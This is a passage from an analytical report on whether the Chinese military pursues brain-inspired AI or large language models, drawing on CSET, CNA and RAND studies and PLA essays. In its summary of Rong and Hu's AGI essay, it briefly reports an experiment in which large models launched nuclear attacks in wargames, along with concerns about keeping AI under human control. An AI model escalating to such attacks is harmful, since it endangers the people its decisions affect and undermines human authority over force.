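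Funding goes in both directions between the military and civilian research. The 2026 survey, which has Tsinghua authors, received a defence grant, but civilian money also supported it, as well as NUDT's NosralC and Unicorn designs. In these examples, civilian funders support military engineers more often than the reverse, although the phrase "military-civil fusion" suggests an army quietly paying universities. The sample is tiny, and researchers on classified projects would not publish their funding.

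Shared laboratories give military scientists regular access to civilian work. AMS is a partner in the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, which the city set up in 2018 with several local universities. Hannas and colleagues put its planned budget at 400 million yuan a year at full capacity. Partnership gives AMS a say in a well-funded institute, but it isn't evidence of which projects, if any, AMS asked for.

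Medical institutes may be the oldest link. Poo and colleagues list the Third Military Medical University among the 23 partners of CAS's centre for brain science and intelligence technology. The centre requires its members to spend at least two weeks a year teaching, lecturing and doing experiments at other partner institutions, and it has introduced joint supervision of graduate students. These arrangements are effective ways to spread knowledge, but the centre studies dementia, autism and depression as well as computing, and a military medical university has obvious reasons to be interested in those conditions.

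The links make borrowing easy and help explain why military texts resemble civilian ones. They are poor evidence of a hidden weapons project, because a country that only wanted its military doctors and engineers to keep up with civilian science would create the same links.

### The reported military brain science programme

The best candidate for level 4 is the unannounced military brain science plan that Kania inferred from scattered references. These include a seminar's list of research directions and signs that the CMC's Science and Technology Commission funded projects.

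The Chinese military has its own institute for cognition and brain science, at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS), so it probably has a plan for the subject.

No public document sets out a budget, research directions and targets for each direction for a military brain plan, as the 2021 call did. The "plan" could therefore be a large programme with its own budget, a series of small grants under one heading, or a proposal that the commission discussed and only partly funded. The NUDT and AMS chip researchers who name their funders credit civilian programmes or defence laboratories, not a military brain plan, so there is little sign that such a plan supports unclassified chip work.

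The military plan's subject is also uncertain. "Military brain science" covers fatigue, injury, enhancement and attacks on an opponent's thinking, as well as machines that copy the brain. The civilian project gave only six of its 44 main directions to brain-inspired machines, and a military plan with similar proportions would be mostly about soldiers' brains. Official confirmation would therefore show that the PLA funds brain science, but not whether it is trying to build a general military intelligence.

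### What the CSET studies count

Hannas, Chang and their colleagues at CSET have made the largest counts of Chinese research in this field. They did not set out to count military authors, so their figures are not evidence of a PLA programme.

For the 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues searched Chinese-language journals from 2010 to 2019 and found about 22,000 documents on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. They removed papers that only touched on these subjects and checked the rest by hand, which left 561 on brain-inspired AI. They then sorted the papers' keywords into ten categories of hard problem, such as planning and continual learning, and 352 fitted at least one.

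The 2022 study is a list of institutions. The authors chose them for their standing, achievements, publications and stated aims, and referred readers to other work for military questions. A fourth study, from May 2025, is about AI in one city, Wuhan.

For the 2023 study, CSET collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 on what the study's authors consider steps towards general AI. They started with search terms in both languages, kept the relevant papers and looked for more by the same authors, then repeated the process with funding codes, subject codes and conference lists.

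| Study | Final collection | Military presence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 561 papers on brain-inspired AI, about 30 research centres, 20 leading scientists | No centre belongs to the PLA, though AMS is a partner in one; none of the 20 biographies lists a PLA post |
| 2022 | About 30 organisations | Military use left to other studies |
| 2023 | 850 papers, 370 Chinese institutions | No PLA body among the 12 most productive; one of the ten most productive authors, Wang Feiyue, has an NUDT post |

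The clearest figure for military involvement is still from the group's 2024 study of brain-computer interfaces, in which NUDT accounted for under 4 per cent of the papers.

These numbers are low partly because of how the 2023 study selected papers. It left out many on military applications because the technology was old and the purpose more political than scientific, though it kept some in which the technology was advanced. That was reasonable for a study of general AI, but it makes the PLA's absence from the top 12 weak evidence about how much military research there is.

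Studies of this kind face a more general objection. Researchers who search for papers on brain-inspired and general AI, and discard the rest, may find several hundred without showing that a programme connects them. Chinese scientists publish so much that a similar search might turn up a "programme" in almost any subject. The categories in the 2023 study are also wide enough to include ordinary machine learning that aims at a human-like ability, even if its designers took nothing from the brain. The study defends this in a note with Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter if it catches mice.

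CSET replies that the collection is meant to check whether Chinese scientists who claim to be working towards general AI are publishing research that fits the claim, not to represent Chinese AI research in general. It acknowledges that papers on routine applications far outnumber those in the collection, that it excluded thousands of them, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection. It offers the selected papers and their data for inspection.

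The reply holds for the narrow claim that the scientists mean what they say, since hundreds of serious papers on the relevant problems are good evidence of that. It doesn't support claims about the size, growth or coordination of the effort, because those need a comparison that the studies lack. Running the same search on papers from South Korea or France would begin to provide one.

One piece of supporting evidence is also weaker than it appears. Of the 20 institutions the group had earlier identified as focused on general AI, 17 appeared again in the 2023 collection, averaging 25.2 papers each, against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The group takes this as confirmation of its earlier choices. But it had searched for work by leading scientists from its previous studies and for papers featured on the websites of AI institutes, so the search method itself produced some of the overlap.

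Growth in the number of papers is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the 2020 study, papers on brain-inspired AI rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, the year the state adopted the China Brain Project. Some of the increase was surely new research, but Jennifer Wang, a neuroscientist who assessed the field for Hannas and colleagues, noted that some provincial institutes happily took the extra money in 2016 and continued their existing work. Keyword counts of PLA papers have the same problem, because military laboratories have just as much reason to describe existing work in terms that attract funding.

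## How brain-inspired AI ranks against large language models in PLA writing

Brain-inspired AI was a minor subject in the PLA's general writing on AI even before large language models became popular, and it still is. Two American studies have sampled this writing, one for 2017 to 2020 and the other for 2024 to mid-2025, and neither lists brain-inspired AI among the main themes. When Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote about human-level machines in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, they used the large language model as their example.

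### Two surveys of PLA writing

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for the research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) analysed 52 articles. They searched six Chinese newspapers for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" in articles published between 18 October 2017, the day Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 per cent of the articles, and AMS authors wrote more than a quarter.

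Thirty-four of the articles discussed people and machines working together, 31 discussed data, algorithms or computing power, and 11 raised ethical problems. The brain came up in other ways. Some writers expected biological computers, along with quantum and optical ones, to provide more computing power for AI. Others wanted to attack the enemy's brain. Two suggested using EEG to "inject" different thoughts into a person, although EEG only records brain activity. Another repeated unnamed media reports that the American military had used a brain-control weapon on Iraqi insurgents in 2007. These writers were interested in what *PLA Daily*'s 2016 article described as controlling the brain rather than imitating it.

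The sample includes a January 2019 essay by Li Minghai. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's translation, Li bases the forecast of machine strategy on "deep neural networks" and mentions AlphaGo, so Li had ordinary deep learning in mind.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study for RAND, another American research organisation. The team reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. They compiled a list of 16 journals by snowballing, which means using known sources to find others. Some of the journals belong to PLA bodies, and PLA researchers often publish in the rest. The team also went through the publications of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science and searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword.

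PLA researchers' main theme is the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They wanted AI to recognise radar signals, track ships, guide missiles and coordinate swarms of drones. The other large theme is logistics, including automated warehouses and programs that predict when equipment will fail. Brain-inspired AI appears neither in the text nor in the titles of the works cited.

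Only two of the Chinese articles that Wang and colleagues cite have "large model" or "large language model" in the title, while nine have "reinforcement learning". Most of the technical papers are about programs trained for one job, such as planning a missile's path. In everyday military engineering, brain-inspired AI competes mainly with these specialised programs.

### How much an absence proves

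A sample can easily miss a specialist subject. If a fraction *p* of all PLA articles on AI were about brain-inspired AI, the chance that *n* articles picked at random would include none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of articles on brain-inspired AI | Chance that 52 articles include none | Chance that 100 articles include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 37% |
| 3% | 21% | 5% |
| 5% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

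The two studies are therefore good evidence that brain-inspired AI makes up less than a tenth of this writing, but they can't rule out a share of 1 per cent. Chinese authors have published thousands of texts on intelligentized warfare, and 1 per cent of 3,000 would be 30 articles, enough for a small but active field.

Neither sample was random, which makes the absence even weaker evidence. The CNA period began a year after *PLA Daily*'s article on imitating the brain and two months after He Fuchu's forecast, so it excluded both. The RAND list has no journals of neuroscience or military medicine, so it could not include work from the military medical institutes. It also omits *Command Control & Simulation*, where Jia and colleagues published their virtual commander in February 2025.

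The RAND study omits a prominent text on one of its own subjects. Wang and colleagues report that PLA authors pay little attention to uncontrollable AI or the risk of escalation. Rong and Hu's essay, co-written by a well-known general, discusses both. It filled a page of a newspaper the researchers searched, during the period they covered. Their reference list leaves it out but includes an essay that ran in the same column two days later. They may have read Rong and Hu's essay and decided not to cite it. If they missed it, they could easily have missed papers on spiking networks too.

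### The January 2025 essay on AGI

If PLA engineers had a promising brain-inspired machine commander, Hu Xiaofeng would be one of the likelier people to have heard of it. He designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, held the rank of major general, wrote more than ten books and won several national science awards. Xi Jinping signed the order awarding him a military merit citation. By 2020, listeners had played his audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform. Hu and Rong both work at the NDU college that studies joint operations, so they know what a machine would have to do to run a campaign.

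In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu begin with the common opinion that large models merely improve existing weapons. They compare this with cyber weapons, from which many countries once expected too much. They argue that AGI would be different because it would react faster and know more than people, and would speed up scientific progress.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start when each side misjudges the other's strength or will. Some scholars conclude that AGI with better judgement would prevent them. Rong and Hu reply that wars have other causes too, and that AGI is opaque and unpredictable. Accurate predictions could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, which makes war more likely.

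It is unclear whether AGI would be the ultimate deterrent. Nobody has practical experience with it, so each side could easily overestimate the other's AGI. If people keep the authority to fire, the deterrent is much weaker, but if they give it up, machines decide who lives. Rong and Hu mention an experiment in which large models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one.

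Rong and Hu consider whether AI would change the nature of war. They draw on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that language shapes human behaviour, so a machine that masters language could reshape a civilisation without being conscious. An army might use faked images and stories to break an enemy's will before any fighting. Rong and Hu conclude that this would still be war, because one side would still be forcing the other to submit.

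Some PLA writers have considered whether AI would overturn the theory of war. A language model can compare the classic works and offer its own views, some of them original. But war is also practical, and these writers think AGI cannot grasp that side of it.

They conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. In the near future, they want the PLA to learn to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI.

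Rong and Hu's essay is unclear about how close AGI is. It describes large models as foreshadowing AGI in one place and as a representative form of it in another. Rong and Hu also misattribute the nuclear experiment to Cornell University, probably because Cornell runs the website where the paper first appeared. The researchers came from Georgia Tech, Stanford and other institutions.

Rong and Hu write about the effects of AGI and say almost nothing about how to build it. A brain-inspired machine of equal ability would raise all four questions, so leaving out that route doesn't mean they reject it. Their choice of example still shows that in 2025 a senior PLA expert on simulated command thought of a language model as the nearest thing to AGI.

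The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* found no visible follow-up to the essay, and saw PLA writing turn to practical matters such as procurement and using DeepSeek's models. Sun Bolin's 2026 article is a small exception, repeating several sentences almost word for word from the editor's note and afterword printed with the essay. But it uses none of Rong and Hu's arguments about deterrence or control, and cites their essay only after a sentence about combat robots.

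### Large models as staff officers

The 2024 review by Gao and colleagues at the People's Armed Police engineering university shows what a military institution wants from large models in practice. They work through two missions, keeping a strong enemy out of a region and rescuing people after an earthquake. In the earthquake mission, the model reads damage reports and emergency plans and helps draft preliminary orders. It then plans how to move reinforcements and suggests how to divide the work during the first 72 hours. Afterwards it helps write the report. These are a staff officer's tasks, and the commander still makes the decisions.

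Gao and colleagues also describe their own system, "Aiwu Large Model+", which they class as under development and in trial use. It combines a language model, military data, a set of smaller programs for particular jobs, and a virtual staff officer that can hold a spoken conversation. It won both sections of a Chinese defence competition in August 2023.

The reviewers list many problems with large models. Good military data are scarce because they are secret, come in different formats and sit on separate networks, and only specialists can label them. The field has no agreed test for choosing a model. Models also make things up, and could leak secrets unless they run offline on isolated networks. Most importantly, they write, large models cannot plan complex military tasks or allocate resources. The reviewers want a large model to interpret an order and break it into parts, and small specialised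 programs to carry out each part.

The review gives brain-inspired methods no role in any of this. The omission is most notable for the shortage of data, because learning from a few examples is one of the main supposed advantages of brain-inspired AI. Gao and colleagues instead recommend using artificial data and letting the model look up documents before it answers, both standard remedies in civilian AI.

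The review also uses 通用人工智能, the ambiguous term for general AI, in a passage about teaching existing language models military vocabulary, so "general-purpose AI" is the better translation there.

### Doubts about any kind of AI

Some PLA authors doubt that AI of any design could master war. In *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang Long (2024) tells naval officers neither to scorn AI nor to believe it can do everything. The article appeared in *People's Navy*, the PLA Navy's newspaper, and the US Naval War College published the translation.

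Zhang concedes that AI will reshape military organisation and even replace the model in which people are at the centre of control and decision. But Zhang argues that it cannot change the essence of war, "the politics of bloodshed", and that soldiers and ordinary people still determine the result, and a just cause and courage still matter. These doubts are mainly about politics and morale, so better technology would not remove them, whether or not it was modelled on the brain.

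Most of the writers in the CNA sample also expected people to stay in charge. Pollpeter and Kerrigan think many of them were influenced by the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. The main promise of brain-inspired AI is a machine with human-like judgement. Making that promise comes close to contradicting a political principle, though *PLA Daily* has published several writers who made it.

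Other doubts have little to do with how a machine thinks. CSET studied 59 sceptical Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and many were about data, sensors, communications and testing. In *Military Rules before Algorithms* (军规先于算法), a *PLA Daily* essay that People's Daily Online reposted on 1 October 2026, Li argues that a technical lead does not automatically give an army more combat power. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command.

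### Texts that discuss both routes

Sun's article covers both large models and machines modelled on the brain, but doesn't combine them. Sun, a major general born in 1936, once headed the operations research institute at AMS. Sun calls large models the mainstream of AI, but says they have not yet achieved a real breakthrough in command. Sun also says their need for big buildings and a lot of maintenance and energy conflicts with the need for a modern headquarters to be small, mobile and spread out.

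Sun's solution is to keep the models in data centres and connect headquarters to them, which would also cut the staff to a few key people. Neuromorphic engineers try to solve the same problem by building computers that are smaller and use less power. These would still work if the enemy jammed the connection, but they are far from ready for a model of this size. At one synapse per parameter, the version of GPT-3 that Sun mentions would fill about 3,900 Unicorn processors.

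Sun discusses the brain near the end, arguing that intelligence is nothing mysterious. In Sun's view, if scientists understood how the brain remembers, thinks and reasons, hundreds of millions of circuits that imitated neurons would have a similar kind of intelligence. Gaining that understanding is most of the difficulty. Sun recommends no research on imitating the brain and does not connect the idea with large models. The references include 13 *PLA Daily* articles from 2025, of which two have "large model" in the title, one has "AGI" and none has "brain-inspired".

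Wang Weidong's proposal for large models built on the brain's sensory coding comes closer to a combination, but not to a military one.

A more practical combination would have a large model at headquarters assign each drone an area to search, and a neuromorphic chip on board recognise vehicles after the drone lost contact. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Sun propose this, though it would fit Gao and colleagues' plan to have a large model direct small programs. It would not bring a brain-inspired general machine any closer, because the chip would only need to do one job well.

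Civilian advocates are more explicit about how brain-inspired AI and large models could fit together. Interviewed in *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (Ji, 2026), the neuroscientist Zhang Xu says that mainstream AI has reached a bottleneck because of its power use, cost and weak data security, and that brain-inspired AI is the way forward. But he also expects hospitals, small laboratories and households to build their own specialised large models on light brain-inspired machines. Large models would then remain in use, with only the underlying hardware and methods changing.

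Training a model locally would suit an army that keeps its data on isolated networks, though Zhang mentions no military user. Zhang helps set up companies in this field, and gives no evidence for the claim that brain-inspired systems avoid making things up. The field is still small. Ji puts total investment in China at more than 3 billion yuan, about as much as the science ministry offered in its 2021 call alone.

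### Displaced, narrowed or hidden?

Brain-inspired AI was not a main theme in the CNA sample, which ends two years before the release of ChatGPT. This suggests that it had no prominent place from which large models could displace it. Large models may have replaced it in a smaller discussion about machines with human-level judgement. In 2016 and 2017, Song Wen and He Fuchu looked to the brain for such abilities, and in 2025 Rong and Hu looked to language models. But these are different people at different institutions, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A fairer test would compare what the same authors wrote before and after ChatGPT.

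The public evidence fits better with the idea that brain-inspired work has narrowed to low-power hardware, although the change seems to be mainly in the essays. Essayists seem to make fewer grand promises about brain-like weapons, while engineers have carried on much as before. NUDT's engineers were already working on neuromorphic chips before ChatGPT, and defence engineers were still publishing on them in 2026, for modest uses such as vision on small devices. Wang Weidong, however, still presents the brain as the route to strong AI.

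The ambitious work could also continue out of public view. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may keep discussion of some sensitive subjects in classified or internal journals. They are explaining the absence of other topics, such as weapons of mass destruction, but the same could be true of a brain-inspired commander. The reported military brain science plan and Qiyuan Laboratory's recruitment for "bio-intelligence" are compatible with this. But NUDT and AMS engineers publish their neuromorphic designs openly, so the PLA does not treat the whole field as secret.

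A hidden programme would be more likely if the PLA bought neuromorphic hardware for a command system, or if a productive research group suddenly stopped publishing. Until a sign like these appears, narrowing is the most likely of the three explanations.
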